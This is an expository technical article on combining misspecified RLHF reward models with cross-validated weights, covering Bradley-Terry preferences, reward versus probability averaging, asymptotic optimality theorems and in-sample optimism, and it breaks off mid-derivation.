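# Cross-validated weighting of misspecified reward models, and what happens when the candidates are tuned on the same data

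## What does it mean to average reward models that are all wrong?

A reward model is a machine-learning model trained to score a response to a prompt, giving a higher number, or reward, to responses people prefer. Developers of large language models use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which another model, the policy, learns to write responses that earn high rewards. The reward model is an imperfect substitute for human judges. Reward models that differ in architecture, features or training procedure tend to make errors on different prompts, so one remedy is to average several of them, giving more weight to those that better predict people's choices on data not used to train them. Under certain conditions, statistical theory guarantees that such weights become as good as the best possible weights, even when every model in the average is wrong.

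### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Reward models learn from preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a record of which one a judge preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The user preferred the longer answer. Nobody scored either response, so the reward must be inferred from comparisons alone.

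The usual bridge between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. For a prompt x and responses a and b, it sets

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap, and σ is the logistic function. A gap of zero gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of ln 4 (about 1.39) gives 0.8, and a gap of −ln 4 gives 0.2. The reward gap is the logarithm of the odds that a judge picks a.

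Training minimises the log loss, which for one pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the recorded choice. The loss is 0.223 if that probability was 0.8 and 1.609 if it was 0.2, and a model that always gives 0.5 has a loss of 0.693 on every pair. Liu and colleagues point out that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, training is logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. In current practice, the features come from a pretrained language model, and training adjusts the whole network.

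Since only the gap enters the formula, adding a constant to all rewards for one prompt changes no prediction and no loss, and the constant can differ between prompts. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that each reward model in a group may therefore have different constants, which makes the minimum or median of their rewards meaningless. A weighted mean does not have this problem, because the constants average to another constant, which cancels in the gap. The scale of the rewards is not arbitrary, because doubling every reward would change a prediction of 0.8 to 0.94. Models trained by log loss therefore all have gaps measured in log odds, so it makes sense to average those gaps.

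### What "wrong" means here

A reward model can be correct even though people's choices are partly random. In a small study in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their own judgements after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. A person who picks one response with probability 0.8, independently each time, would agree with themselves at the same rate (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). A reward model that gave that response a probability of 0.8 would be correct and still have an expected log loss of 0.500. A model's error is therefore its excess loss, which is its expected log loss minus that of the true preference probabilities.

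A reward model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the true preference probabilities. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) splits the expected log loss into a part that does not depend on the model and a part proportional to the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true preference probabilities and the model's. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero only when they coincide. As data grow, the fit therefore approaches the pseudo-true model, which is the version of the model with the smallest average divergence. Collecting more pairs does not remove the pseudo-true model's excess loss.

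Pukdee and colleagues also show this in a simulation. They built two sets of artificial preferences with the same best Bradley-Terry approximation, one that followed the model and one that did not. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned rewards were close to the common target in both cases (root-mean-square errors of 0.098 and 0.073, respectively). But the average error in the predicted probabilities was 0.028 where the model was correct and 0.066 where it was not.

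A common cause of misspecification in real preference data is that the judge knows something that is missing from the model's input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context. In their example, users of a college-admissions chatbot rate information about a grant for low-income students. The ratings depend on the user's income, but the reward model has only the text. The instructions given to judges can also be hidden context. HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic, pools comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness, and a model trained on the pooled data has no label showing which criterion applied.

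Annotators also disagree with one another. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorts the causes of disagreement in two datasets, which include differences over length, formatting, taste and how a model should refuse a request. A reward model can represent disagreement on any single pair, since a 60–40 split is just a probability of 0.6, but it fails across pairs when no set of scores, one per response, reproduces all the splits. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences also tended to pick up spurious cues such as text format.

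Intransitive choices are the clearest example of misspecification, because even a larger network cannot fit them if it still outputs one reward per response. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3. To match these probabilities, each of the three reward gaps would have to be ln 2, but the gaps around the cycle must add to zero. The pseudo-true model therefore gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 0.5 for every pair. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that such cycles can arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons.

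AI judges, which now supply some preference labels in place of people, can also have cyclic preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open-weight language models make repeated pairwise choices on four tasks. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, one model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and, by a clear margin, the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly every combination of model and task, the researchers found more inconsistencies than a single ranking plus random noise could produce, and the excess persisted when they held the wording and the order of presentation fixed.

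Finally, the logistic curve may be the wrong shape. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a source of bias, along with overly small models and cyclic preferences.

The best version of a wrong model, the pseudo-true model, depends on which pairs are in the data. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry form, the optimal reward changes with the distribution of responses that people compare. The pseudo-true model can also rank responses in an order that few would endorse. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if all pairs are equally common and the reward function is otherwise unrestricted, the fit ranks responses by their average probability of winning, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count. For example, if A beats both B and C with probability 0.55, and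 B beats C with probability 0.95, A is more likely than not to win each of its match-ups. But B gets the highest reward, because its average is 0.70 and A's is 0.55.

### Averaging rewards and averaging probabilities

Now take M candidates, that is, M reward models together with the procedures that train them. Candidate m gets a weight wₘ. The weights are non-negative and sum to one. Write dₘ for the reward gap that candidate m gives to a pair. There are two natural ways to combine the candidates into one prediction:

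- Reward averaging: P(a preferred to b) = σ(w₁d₁ + … + w_M d_M)
- Probability averaging: P(a preferred to b) = w₁σ(d₁) + … + w_M σ(d_M)

Both combine the models' outputs; averaging the parameters of the networks is a different operation.

The literature on combining forecasts has studied both probability averaging and reward averaging for decades. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, and others call probability averaging linear pooling. Reward averaging is logarithmic pooling, because a reward gap is a log odds. The two methods nearly agree when the candidates do, but can diverge when one candidate is very confident. With equal weights and candidate probabilities of 0.001 and 0.5, probability averaging gives about 0.25, whereas *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) puts the logarithmic pool at roughly 0.03. An extreme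 reward gap therefore strongly affects a reward average, which helps if the confidence is justified and hurts if it is not.

The formulas also model the judge differently. Probability averaging is a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, as though a judge of type m were drawn at random with probability wₘ and then made the choice. Reward averaging models a single judge whose reward is the weighted average of the candidates' rewards. A mixture can therefore represent patterns of choice that no single reward can. Suppose three candidates are each almost certain of their ranking, one with A over B over C, one with B over C over A, and one with C over A over B. Equal probability averaging gives 2/3 for each step of the cycle described above, which matches the judges' choices. If the three candidates use equally spaced rewards, equal reward averaging makes all the reward gaps zero.

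Pairwise data do not support reading the weights in a mixture as shares of the population. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) stress in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that, without annotator identities, infinitely many mixtures fit the same preference probabilities.

Averaging rewards has a practical advantage for RLHF because policy training ordinarily needs one number per response, which the average provides directly. An average of Bradley-Terry probabilities is generally not a Bradley-Terry model, so it may not correspond to any reward function. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) encounters this problem when merging rankings of language models across prompts, and fits a new logistic model to the averaged probabilities.

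Both kinds of averaging make good weights easy to find, because the log loss is convex in the weights. For reward averaging, let dₘ be candidate m's reward gap in favour of the recorded choice. The loss on a pair is then log(1 + e^(−s)), where s = w₁d₁ + … + w_M d_M. This is convex in s, and s is linear in the weights. For probability averaging, let pₘ be the probability that candidate m gave to the recorded choice. The loss is −log(w₁p₁ + … + w_M p_M), again a convex function of a linear one. Sums of convex functions are convex, and so is the set of permitted weights. Any local minimum of the total loss is therefore a global minimum, and a standard optimiser will find it.

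Neyman and Roughgarden obtain the result for reward averaging from a general theorem that matches each way of scoring forecasts with its own way of pooling them. The match matters because reward averaging can lose convexity under squared error. If two candidates assign probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 to the recorded choice, their squared errors are 0.81 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.53. Averaging their rewards equally gives the choice a probability of 0.25 and a squared error of 0.56, which is higher than that mean.

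### Choosing the weights by cross-validation

The true expected loss is unknown, so the weights have to come from data. Scoring each candidate on the pairs that trained it would favour whichever candidate memorised them best. K-fold cross-validation avoids this by scoring every candidate only on pairs absent from its training. Phillips, van der Laan and colleagues (2022), in *Practical considerations for specifying a super learner*, credit the idea of combining models in this way to David Wolpert, who proposed it in 1992 under the name "stacking", and to Leo Breiman, who showed in 1996 how well non-negative weights work. Biostatisticians know it as the super learner. In the form that Pita Zambrano and Luque-Fernandez (2026), in *Super Learner*, set out, applied to preference pairs, it runs as follows:

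1. Split the n preference pairs into K folds of about equal size.
2. For each fold, train every candidate on the other K − 1 folds and record the reward gap it gives to each pair in the fold left out.
3. Pool these out-of-fold predictions in a table with n rows, one per pair, and M columns, one per candidate.
4. Find the weights that minimise the average log loss over the whole table.
5. Retrain every candidate on all n pairs and apply the weights to the retrained versions.

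Phillips and colleagues say K typically ranges from 2 to 20. With K = 20, each training run uses 95% of the data, so the scored versions closely resemble the final ones, but each candidate must be trained 21 times. For probability averaging, the table can hold probabilities instead of gaps. Pita Zambrano and Luque-Fernandez list several losses for the fourth step. For yes-or-no outcomes, they recommend the log-likelihood, which is log loss with the sign reversed, if the goal is calibrated probabilities.

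The method never scores the final reward models, which are trained on the full data. It weights the candidate training procedures using models trained on most of the data, and step 5 assumes that each procedure behaves much the same way on all of it.

### A worked example

Suppose half of all pairs differ only in accuracy and the other half only in tone. The better response comes first in each pair, and people prefer it with probability 0.8. Model A has a feature for accuracy but none for tone, so it learns the correct reward gap of ln 4 on accuracy pairs, but its gap on tone pairs is zero whatever its parameters. Model B has a feature for tone but none for accuracy, so it learns a gap of ln 4 on tone pairs and has a gap of zero on accuracy pairs. Both models are misspecified, and these gaps are the pseudo-true predictions they reach with unlimited data.

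| Prediction | Accuracy pairs | Tone pairs | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A alone | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.597 |
| Model B alone | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.597 |
| Probability averaging, weights ½ and ½ | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.555 |
| Reward averaging, weights ½ and ½ | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.544 |
| Sum of the rewards, weights 1 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.500 |

Equal weights are the best choice here among weights that sum to one, because the problem is symmetric in the two models and the loss is convex. With enough data, cross-validation would find them. With these weights, averaging the rewards removes a little over half of the excess loss of either model alone, and averaging the probabilities removes somewhat less than half. The gain comes entirely from the models being wrong in different places, since averaging two copies of model A would give model A. This is why Phillips and colleagues advise assembling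 candidates that learn in different ways.

Neither average reaches the truth, because weights that sum to one keep the combined prediction for a pair between the lowest and highest of the candidates' predictions. Getting 0.8 on both kinds of pair takes a weight of 1 on each model's reward, since each model contributes ln 4 on the kind of pair it is informative about and zero on the other. A guarantee of doing as well as the best weights that sum to one would therefore ensure only a loss of 0.544 in this case, although the same two models can be combined to reach 0.500.

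Requiring the weights to sum to one can also prevent the same evidence from being counted twice. If both models had been correct everywhere, adding their rewards would have turned a probability of 0.8 into 0.94 and raised the log loss from 0.500 to 0.615. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on personalised models, keeps weights that sum to one but divides the combined reward gap by a temperature that is also fitted to the data. With equal weights, a temperature of ½ recovers the truth in the example, and a temperature of 1 gives the ordinary average. Probability averaging has no equally simple remedy, since weights of 1 and 1 would give a "probability" of 1.3.

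## What do cross-validated weights guarantee when every candidate is wrong?

In the worked example, no weights that sum to one could bring the log loss of the two reward models below 0.544. The weights that reach this minimum are the oracle weights, which only someone who knew the true expected loss could compute. The guarantee for cross-validated weights is that, as the number of preference pairs grows,

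(excess loss with the cross-validated weights) / (excess loss with the oracle weights) → 1

in probability, meaning that the chance of a ratio noticeably above one shrinks to zero. Statisticians call this property asymptotic optimality.

The ratio compares excess losses because a ratio of total losses can be close to one even when the excess losses differ widely. For instance, model A alone has a total log loss only 10% above that of the equal reward average (0.597 against 0.544), but its excess loss is more than twice as high. *Model Averaging under Flexible Loss Functions* (Gu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) makes the same point about total-loss ratios in earlier theorems.

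### The first theorem

David Wolpert and Leo Breiman supported stacking with simulations but had no theorem to explain why it worked. Hansen and Racine proved one for linear regression in *Jackknife model averaging* (2012). Their method leaves out one observation at a time and scores predictions by squared error.

Squared error gives the cross-validation score a simple form. Take each candidate's error on an observation that was absent from its training. Because the weights sum to one, the average's error is the weighted mean of the candidates' errors, and the mean of its square is

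CV(w) = Σₘ Σₗ wₘ wₗ Sₘₗ,

where Sₘₗ is the mean, over all observations, of candidate m's error times candidate l's error. The entry Sₘₘ is candidate m's own mean squared error, and the other entries measure how far two candidates err together. If two candidates each have a mean squared error of 1 and S₁₂ is 0.4, equal weights give a score of 0.7. If S₁₂ is 1, they give 1, and averaging gains nothing. Standard software minimises such a quadratic function almost instantly. Least squares even makes retraining unnecessary, because an exact formula recovers each left-out error from the ordinary fit. Log loss keeps the convexity but has no exact formula of this kind, only approximations.

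In plain words, the conditions of the theorem are these:

- The observations are a random sample.
- The outcomes always contain some noise, and extreme noise is rare.
- No single observation keeps a noticeable influence on any candidate's fit as the data grow.
- The number of candidates with equally many coefficients grows very slowly, if at all.
- The expected squared error of the best average, summed over all n observations, grows without limit.

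For the proof, Hansen and Racine also restrict the weights to a grid, such as multiples of one tenth. They regard this as a technical artefact and ignore it in practice.

Misspecification matters because of the last condition. A correct regression with 10 coefficients and a noise variance of 1 has a summed expected squared error of 10, whether there are 100 observations or a million, because the error per observation is inversely proportional to the number of observations. A wrong model also has a bias that more data do not remove, so its summed error keeps growing. The theorem therefore covers cases in which every candidate is only an approximation.

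### What averaging gained in a study of earnings

Hansen and Racine tried the method on 526 people from the 1976 US Current Population Survey, predicting the logarithm of hourly earnings. In each of 1,000 random splits, they fitted the candidates to between 100 and 500 people and predicted the earnings of the rest. One set of candidates had thirty regressions, from a constant to a model with 30 coefficients, and the other had eleven, from single-variable regressions to a model with 64 coefficients.

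The table gives the median squared prediction error of a single model, divided by that of the cross-validated average. Values above 1 mean that averaging had the lower error. The single model is the one with the best cross-validation score (CV), Akaike information criterion (AIC) or Bayesian information criterion (BIC). AIC and BIC penalise a model for its number of coefficients.

| People used for fitting | 30 candidates: CV | AIC | BIC | 11 candidates: CV | AIC | BIC |
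|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.34 | 0.98 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 300 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.00 |

With thirty candidates and little data, averaging clearly helped. With eleven candidates, it did essentially no better than picking the one with the best cross-validation score, and at the smallest sample size it did 2% worse. At that size, an older averaging method, which uses a penalty for complexity instead of held-out scores, had 4.46 times the error of the cross-validated average. Hansen and Racine suspect the cause is the method's noise estimate, which comes from the largest candidate. With 500 people, the older method's error was 1% lower than that of the cross-validated average.

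These results are consistent with the theorem, which compares the chosen weights with the best weights, not with the best single model in a small sample. Most of the gain had disappeared by the time the sample reached 500 people, so the practical benefit can be largest in small samples, where an asymptotic theorem guarantees the least.

### Theorems for yes-or-no outcomes

A recorded preference is a yes-or-no outcome, for which log loss is more natural than squared error. Four later theorems come closer to this case:

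- Ando and Li (2017), in *A Weight-Relaxed Model Averaging Approach for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, treat logistic regression and related models.
- Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Model averaging prediction by K-fold cross-validation*, extend the theory to K folds and apply it to credit card default.
- Yu, Zhang and Liang (2024), in *Unified optimal model averaging with a general loss function based on cross-validation*, cover a broad class of losses and allow observations to depend on one another.
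- Wan, Fang and Jiang (2025), in *High-Dimensional Model Averaging via Cross-Validation*, allow more features, and even more candidates, than observations.

They differ in what they average. A logistic regression converts a weighted sum of features, called the linear predictor, into a probability. For preference data, the linear predictor is the reward gap, so averaging linear predictors means averaging rewards.

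| Theorem | Averages | Weights | Loss that chooses the weights | Held out each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ando and Li | Linear predictors | Each from 0 to 1, with any sum | Log loss | One observation |
| Zhang and Liu | Probabilities | Sum to one | Squared error | One fold |
| Yu and colleagues | Probabilities | Sum to one | Log loss, among others | One observation or one subject |
| Wan and colleagues | Linear predictors | Sum to one | Log loss, among others | One fold |

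The entry for Zhang and Liu's loss follows the description by Wan and colleagues, who say that Zhang and Liu's work, unlike their own, is restricted to squared error. The theorem of Wan and colleagues is the closest match to the procedure set out earlier, which averages rewards using K folds and log loss.

In linear regression with squared error, each candidate's best possible fit is a projection of the true means, so it always exists. With log loss it may not exist, so Ando and Li had to prove that a logistic regression has such a fit, called the pseudo-true model, when every true probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. If everyone always preferred the more accurate response, a larger fitted reward gap would always fit better, so no finite gap would be best.

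Ando and Li also drop the requirement that weights sum to one, which allows the weights of 1 and 1 that recovered the truth in the accuracy-and-tone example. For linear regressions whose features do not overlap, they work out that the best weight for each candidate is s / (1 + s), where s is the signal the candidate captures relative to the noise in its fit. A candidate with s = 9 gets a weight of 0.9 no matter how many other good candidates there are.

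In one simulation, Ando and Li generated yes-or-no outcomes from 70 relevant variables, deleted 20 of those variables, and gave each method 100 observations. The mean squared error in the log odds was 43.0 for their method with ten small candidates, and 35.9 when they also tuned the number and size of the candidates. It was 54.6 for averaging with weights derived from AIC, and 57.6 for the lasso, a standard method for regressions with many variables. The AIC weights sum to one, while Ando and Li's need not, but the two sets of weights also come from different criteria, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of removing that constraint.

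The theorems also cover different predictions. Ando and Li treat the predictors as fixed, and Yu and colleagues likewise measure loss on new outcomes for observations already in the sample. For reward models, this would mean new judgements of the same pairs. The theorem of Wan and colleagues covers new pairs from the same distribution, which is closer to what a developer needs.

### How the proof works

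The proofs use different technical tools, but they can all be laid out in four steps. Let R(w) be the expected excess loss of the final average with weights w, after every candidate has been refitted on all the data. Let C(w) be the held-out loss with the same weights, minus the loss of the true preference probabilities, a constant that does not affect which weights are best.

1. **Held-out loss is unbiased for the fold fits.** A candidate's version for one fold never saw the outcomes in that fold. For any weights fixed in advance, the average loss on the fold therefore has the right expected value, namely the true expected loss of the versions trained on the other folds. Ando and Li's algebra shows where this matters. Their cross-validation score contains a sum in which the noise in each outcome multiplies the left-out prediction for the same observation. Each product has an expected value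 of zero, because the prediction does not depend on that noise. It would no longer be zero if the outcome had influenced the prediction by some other route, such as tuning.

2. **The agreement holds for all weights at once.** For any single set of weights, the law of large numbers brings the held-out loss close to its expected value. But the optimiser searches every possible set and could settle on one whose score is low by luck. Hansen and Racine control this with their finite grid. Yu and colleagues use continuity instead: similar weights have similar losses, so a fine grid can stand in for all the weights between its points. Under reward averaging, the log loss on a pair never changes by more than the combined reward gap does. If all the candidates' gaps lie between −5 and 5, moving 0.001 of weight from one candidate to another changes the loss by at most 0.01. Probability averaging is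 more delicate, because the log loss becomes arbitrarily steep as the probability of the recorded choice approaches zero. The condition that Yu and colleagues place on the loss then amounts to keeping probabilities away from 0 and 1.

3. **Fold fits and full-data fits approach the same limit.** The proofs connect the models that cross-validation scores with the retrained ones in the final average through the pseudo-true model, which both approach as data grow. For logistic regression, Ando and Li show that the left-out prediction differs from the ordinary one by an amount that depends on how strongly an observation influences its own fit. The difference disappears if no observation has much influence.

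4. **The remaining errors are small beside the unavoidable excess loss.** Let Δ be the largest difference between C(w) and R(w) for any weights. Write ŵ for the cross-validated weights and w° for the oracle weights. Since ŵ has the lowest held-out loss,

   R(ŵ) ≤ C(ŵ) + Δ ≤ C(w°) + Δ ≤ R(w°) + 2Δ.

   Dividing by R(w°) shows that the ratio is at most 1 + 2Δ / R(w°).

Suppose Δ is 0.001. If the oracle weights have an excess loss of 0.02, the ratio is at most 1.1. If their excess loss is 0.001, the bound rises to 3, so the cross-validated weights could have up to three times the oracle weights' excess loss. In both cases the difference in excess loss is at most 0.002, and the bound on the ratio rises only because the denominator is smaller.

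### Why a correct candidate breaks the guarantee

If one candidate is correct, giving it all the weight leaves only the error from estimating its parameters. By standard large-sample theory, a correct model with 10 parameters fitted to 10,000 pairs has an expected excess loss of about 10 / (2 × 10,000) = 0.0005. If the cross-validated weights give an expected excess loss of 0.0008, the difference is too small to matter in practice, but the ratio is 1.6. With more data, both excess losses may shrink at the same rate, so the ratio need not approach one.

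The guarantee requires every weighted average of the candidates to be wrong, not just every candidate. The three candidates with cyclic rankings in the previous section were each badly wrong, but the equal average of their probabilities matched the judges' choices. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Multilayer Networks via Model Averaging* (2025) applies the theory to predicting links in networks, and its optimality theorem explicitly covers the case in which no weighted combination of candidates approximates the target well.

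Loosening the constraint on the weights can therefore improve the average even though the guarantee of relative optimality no longer applies. In the accuracy-and-tone example, weights that sum to one leave an excess loss of 0.044, so the ratio is meaningful. With Ando and Li's looser constraint, the oracle weights recover the truth, so the unavoidable excess loss is zero and the condition of their theorem fails.

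If a candidate is instead correct, Yu and colleagues prove that the total weight on correct candidates tends to one, provided that no average of the wrong candidates comes close to the truth. Zhang and Liu, and Gu and colleagues, prove similar results. Wan and colleagues also prove that if the truth depends on s of the p available features, the excess loss is of the order of s × log(p) / n, under further conditions on the candidates. With 10 relevant features out of 4,096 and n = 10,000 pairs, this is 0.008, up to an unspecified constant.

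A user doesn't need to know which case applies, since the procedure is the same in both. Problems arise between the two cases, when no candidate is correct but the best average is only slightly wrong. The excess loss of that average may be too small for the ratio to get close to its limit at the available sample size. The bound in the fourth step still limits how much loss imperfect weights add in absolute terms, which for many purposes is more useful to know than the ratio. Inequalities for finite libraries of candidates bound this added loss directly.

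### How much excess loss is enough?

Yu and colleagues state the requirement numerically, using a quantity they call ξₙ. To define it, they take the pseudo-true version of each candidate, add up the excess loss over all n observations, and double it. ξₙ is the smallest value that any weights achieve. It must grow faster than both √n and n / aₙ, where aₙ describes how quickly the candidates' predictions approach their limits. For an ordinary regression with a fixed number of coefficients, the errors shrink like 1/√n, so aₙ is √n and the two requirements coincide.

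With 10,000 preference pairs and an unavoidable excess loss of 0.02 per pair, ξₙ is 2 × 10,000 × 0.02 = 400, well above √n = 100. If the unavoidable excess loss is 0.001 per pair, ξₙ is only 20, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a ratio near one at this sample size. The condition concerns how ξₙ grows with n, so a constant excess loss of 0.001 would eventually satisfy it, but ξₙ would not overtake √n until there were 250,000 pairs, compared with 625 for an excess loss of 0.02.

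Candidates that learn more slowly need much more data. If their prediction errors shrink like n^(−1/4), the threshold at 10,000 pairs is 10,000^(3/4) = 1,000, so a ξₙ of 400 is now too small. With an excess loss of 0.02, ξₙ exceeds the threshold only after about 390,000 pairs, compared with 625 before.

The hurdle also depends on the number of coefficients in each candidate, q. In a version of the theorem that lets candidates grow with the data, Yu and colleagues put it at √(qn), with a further factor for the number of candidates. For reward models that fit one coefficient to each of 4,096 features from a pretrained language model, √(qn) is 6,400 with 10,000 pairs. Clearing that hurdle would take an unavoidable excess loss of more than 0.32 per pair. A model that always predicts 0.5 has an excess loss of only 0.19 when the true probabilities are all 0.8.

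Penalised regression relaxes this requirement if few features matter. In Wan and colleagues' theorem, the ratio differs from one by an amount of order T / ξ. Here ξ is now the unavoidable excess loss per pair, and T = √(s log(pK) / n) for K candidates with at most s non-zero coefficients each. With s = 10, p = 4,096, K = 5 and n = 10,000 pairs, T is about 0.10, still five times an excess loss of 0.02. T falls to 0.02 at roughly 250,000 pairs.

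These calculations ignore unknown constants, so they give only orders of magnitude. The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, so weights may be nearly optimal even where a theorem doesn't guarantee it. Hansen and Racine, for example, require only that the summed error of the best average grow without limit, however slowly, but their result is restricted to weights on the grid and linear candidates. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Multilayer Networks via Model Averaging* describes the √n requirement as typical of the literature.

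A developer also cannot determine the unavoidable excess loss from a cross-validation score alone. A held-out log loss of 0.55 might include 0.50 from randomness in people's choices and 0.05 from wrong models, or 0.549 and 0.001 respectively. The guarantee would be informative in the first case but nearly uninformative in the second. Separating the two parts requires additional evidence, such as repeated judgements of the same pairs.

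### What the theorems do not promise

Near-optimal weights can still produce a poor average if all the candidates are poor. If model B in the worked example also lacked a feature for tone, every set of weights would predict 0.5 on tone pairs. Cross-validation could then match the oracle weights exactly without reducing the excess loss on those pairs. Hansen and Racine stress that the optimality is relative to weighted averages of the given candidates, and that a model outside the set may do better.

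There is also no guarantee that averaging will beat selection by a useful margin. The oracle weights are at least as good as putting all the weight on the best candidate, but the two may be the same. Wan and colleagues cite a result for least squares with nested candidates, where each model contains all the features of the one before. When all the candidates are wrong, the weight on the largest tends to one under suitable conditions, so averaging approaches selecting that model.

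Even when averaging helps, the gain can be small. In a simulation by Yu and colleagues, each of 150 subjects had four yes-or-no outcomes, and all 64 candidates lacked a relevant variable. On the paper's scale, the mean loss was 0.094 with cross-validated weights and 0.101 with a single candidate chosen by cross-validation. Equal weights did far worse, at 0.256, because some candidates were very poor. In the quarter of simulated datasets with the lowest losses, cross-validated weights had no advantage over selecting a single candidate.

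The pairs used for weighting must also represent the pairs the average will be applied to. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) relaxes this requirement by averaging candidates that correct for a change in the inputs to different degrees, and measures excess error under the new distribution. Its theorem again requires the best average to have non-zero excess error.

The largest gap concerns the neural reward models that developers train today. The theorems for yes-or-no outcomes assume that each candidate converges to a stable limit at a known rate. A linear reward model on fixed features meets this assumption, even if the features come from a large pretrained network. But when training adjusts the whole network, versions trained on different folds may converge to different solutions, and the third step of the proof needs a common limit. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple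 Preference Oracles* (2026) similarly assumes rewards that are linear in fixed features for its likelihood-based error bound, and warns that the bound does not automatically extend to jointly trained or overparameterised neural reward models.

Several recent results come near without closing this gap:

- *Combining pre-trained models via localized model averaging* (2026) proves asymptotic optimality for combinations of pretrained models, with weights that a neural network computes separately for each input. The network in its conditions is the one that produces the weights, and the theorem does not concern reward models.
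- *Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Model Averaging for Conditional Generative Models* (2026) obtains a comparable result for models that generate data.
- *PEARL* (2025) averages predictors built on learned representations, and proves that its weights asymptotically match or beat equal weights and every single candidate.
- *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) does study averages of reward models, but with equal weights. As the number of training runs grows, their mean approaches the expected reward across runs, which may itself be biased.

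None of these results covers cross-validated weights for large reward models trained end to end on preference pairs. The closest case the existing theory can handle is a set of neural reward models trained entirely on other data and then frozen. Only the weights are then estimated, so the difficulty with fold fits does not arise, and reward averaging reduces to a small logistic regression with one constrained coefficient per model.

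## What happens when reward models are scored on the data they were fitted to?

A developer with one set of preference pairs has to use it for two jobs, training the reward models and weighting them. There are three common ways to do this, and a developer might describe any of them as weighting the models on "the same data":

- Single split: train every candidate on one part of the pairs, freeze it, and choose the weights on the rest.
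- Cross-validation: choose the weights on out-of-fold predictions, then retrain every candidate on all the pairs.
- In-sample weighting: train every candidate once on all the pairs, and choose the weights on those same pairs.

Only in-sample weighting scores a model on pairs that it has already seen. The four-step proof in the previous section shows why this matters.

With a single split, the held-out loss is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss of the models that will be averaged. Each model is fitted only once, so the proof doesn't need its third step, which connects the fold fits to the retrained models. However, fitting and weighting each use fewer pairs. With five candidates and 2,000 pairs for weighting, estimating the four free weights adds roughly 4 / (2 × 2,000) = 0.001 to the expected log loss.

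Cross-validation uses every pair for both jobs but needs all four steps, including the third, which Yu and colleagues state as an assumption.

In-sample weighting also scores the final models, so it doesn't have to account for differences between the versions scored and the versions used. But the first step fails, because each recorded choice has influenced the prediction it is used to judge.

| Step of the proof | Single split | Cross-validation | In-sample weighting |
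|---|---|---|---|
| The score is unbiased for the models it scores | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| The score is close to the true loss for all weights at once | Holds under the usual conditions | Holds under the usual conditions | Holds only if the bias vanishes |
| The scored and final models approach the same limit | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| The errors are small beside the unavoidable excess loss | Needed | Needed | Needed, with the bias counted as an error |

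### Optimism

The bias of in-sample scoring is called optimism, a term that *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) traces to a 1986 paper by the statistician Bradley Efron. For candidate m it is

Oₘ = (expected log loss of m on a new pair) − (mean log loss of m on its training pairs).

Efron showed that expected optimism is a covariance. For squared error, *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) writes it as 2/n times the sum, over all n observations, of the covariance between each outcome and the value the model fits to it. *Assessing prediction error of nonparametric regression and classification under Bregman divergence* sets out the more general theorem, and for log loss the result is easy to derive. Let y be 1 if the judge picked response a and 0 if the judge picked b, and let d be the fitted reward gap in favour of a. The log loss is then

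log(1 + e^d) − yd.

Suppose a second judge, with the same probability of picking a, gives a fresh answer y′ on the same pair. The first term of the loss doesn't change, so the expected loss rises by E[yd] − E[y′d]. Since y′ had no influence on d, this difference is Cov(y, d).

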